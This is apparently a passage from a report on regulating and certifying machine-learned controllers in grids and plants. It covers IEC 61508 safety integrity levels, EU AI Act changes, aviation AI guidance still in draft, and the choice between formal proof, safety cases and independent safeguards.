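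The amendment also moves machinery out of the Act's direct rules. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain until then, and that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

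### Functional safety and IEC 61508

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system working correctly, such as a shutdown valve closing when pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, the main international functional safety standard for electronic and programmable systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the range of failure rates permitted at each level and how much failure-free testing would support the upper limit of that range under the 3/n rule.

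| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use | Failure-free hours required | Chance of failing when needed, if rarely used | Failure-free trials required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | 1 to 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342 years) | 0.1 to 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,420 years) | 0.01 to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,200 years) | 0.001 to 0.01% | 30,000 |

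Engineers can calculate hardware failure rates from data on each part. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming error causes the same failure whenever the software receives the same inputs. The standard therefore controls software through development methods that get stricter with each safety integrity level (SIL), such as writing down every requirement, tracing the code back to the requirements and testing each part of the code. It highly recommends formal proof only at SIL 4.

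These methods do not suit trained networks well. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes machine-learned functions as inferred from data instead of hard-coded from requirements, so an engineer has nothing to trace the code back to. Testing every line also shows very little, because a single input to an ordinary feedforward network runs nearly all the code. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. That entry predates modern neural networks, and a developer can depart from it with a written justification.

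The standard lets engineers avoid this problem by leaving the controller outside the safety function and relying on a separate safeguard. They then may not claim that the controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good it is. The safeguard must be independent of the controller, and the analysis must cover every reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure of the controller. This is hard to do for a policy that may run the plant in unfamiliar ways.

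Suppose that society tolerates one accident in 10,000 years. If the controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours (11.4 years), the safeguard may fail at most once in 880 demands, which is SIL 2. But that failure rate needs evidence, and the four-year record at Yokkaichi supports only a bound of one failure in 12,000 hours. At that rate, the safeguard may fail at most once in 7,300 demands, which is SIL 3. Uncertainty about the network therefore raises the requirement on the safeguard by one level, which is expensive but feasible, whereas proving the network itself to SIL 3 by testing would take thousands of years.

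### Standards in preparation

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers the use of AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. The industrial deployments with separate interlocks belong to the second group. ISO and IEC are now developing a more formal specification, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, the specification's scope includes specific details on machine learning. Comments on a draft of its third part, a set of examples with the same title as the report, closed on 11 April 2026.

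Aviation has gone further in working out what evidence a trained network needs. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies has worked on a guide called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate paper on what the guide lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so the guide alone won't settle how to certify the reinforcement-learning policies used in most of the grid research.

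The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is following a similar order. It published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leave reinforcement learning for later. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A concept paper from June 2026 also covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the user may not be present.

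EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". This includes written requirements, verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment, but not necessarily a proof for every input. A US transport report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), finds uncertainty over how to certify these systems with confidence.

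| Instrument | Main evidence | Fallback and oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 principles | Staged tests, monitoring, logs | Return to non-AI control; people involved in critical decisions | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests against preset thresholds, documentation | Human oversight required; backup plans are one option | Applies to infrastructure from 2 December 2027 |
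| IEC 61508 | Failure rates, prescribed development methods | Independent safeguard if the controller is outside the safety function | Published standard |
| ISO/IEC report of 2024 | None required | Describes conventional safeguards for AI-controlled equipment | Guidance; specification in draft |
| EASA's first proposal | Verification, robustness tests, monitoring | AI assists people or works with them | Draft rules |

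### Proof, a safety case, or no learned parts in safety functions

The people who argue for requiring formal proof are mainly verification researchers and their funders. They argue that only a proof covers the rare events that tests miss. NSF's call for proposals came close to this position but did not demand proof for all inputs. A discussion between two committee members, published by EUROCAE (2025), indicates that aviation's draft guide also includes formal methods.

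With today's tools, a general requirement for proof would keep learned controllers out of most grids and plants, because the largest loop proved safe in the verification competitions has only 12 state variables. The requirement could also be too easy to meet, since the policy u = −0.23x provably always pushes the state in the right direction but still fails. A useful rule would have to specify the property, the disturbances and the period that the proof must cover.

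Electricity rules in Europe and North America already contain a narrower worst-case requirement: a transmission grid must withstand the loss of any single major component. This applies whether a person or a learned controller chose the grid's layout, and engineers can check it by simulating each loss in turn. The largest grid in RL2Grid has 186 lines, so checking them all takes 186 simulations per decision. These simulations cover every case on a list that a regulator can read, but they do not prove that the policy itself is safe.

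A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the water tank, the main claim might be that the town loses pressure at most once in a hundred years. One supporting claim would be that a conventional filter never lets the policy take the level below 4 metres in normal operation, supported by test results. Another would be that crews can isolate a burst within 90 minutes, supported by records from drills. An inspector can challenge each step of the argument. British law requires safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, and EASA follows similar reasoning when it requires a link between test evidence and the safety assessment.

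The flexibility of a safety case is also a weakness, because the company that wants approval writes the argument. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, a public inquiry found that its safety case had been a paperwork exercise by people who assumed the aircraft was already safe. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for Lloyd's Register Foundation, warns that advanced and general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure may create risks that current assurance methods cannot handle. The warning mostly concerns systems such as language models, and a safety case is much easier to make for a small network with two outputs and a conventional safeguard.

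Keeping learned parts out of safety functions is the approach closest to current industry practice. The separate interlocks at Yokkaichi and the separate-safeguard route in IEC 61508 are both consistent with it. The cyber agencies firmly support it for language models and lean towards it for other AI. It removes the need to certify a neural network, and a rarely used safeguard can be tested to SIL 2 with a few hundred trials.

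This works as long as someone can write the safeguard by hand. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI has to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes, which no simple rule on sensor readings can do. Most process plants measure levels, pressures and temperatures, so a hand-written limit is usually possible, but finding the right one takes a worst-case calculation. In the town with the low tank, a minimum level of 4 metres would help, but a shutdown at 1 metre wouldn't.

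The approach is weakest on a transmission grid, where blocking bad switching actions isn't enough. After an outage, a person or a controller still has to choose a good action. If a learned policy makes that choice, it is part of keeping the grid safe, however its supplier classifies it. A regulator would then have to assess a safety case for the policy itself or require human operators to keep making those decisions.
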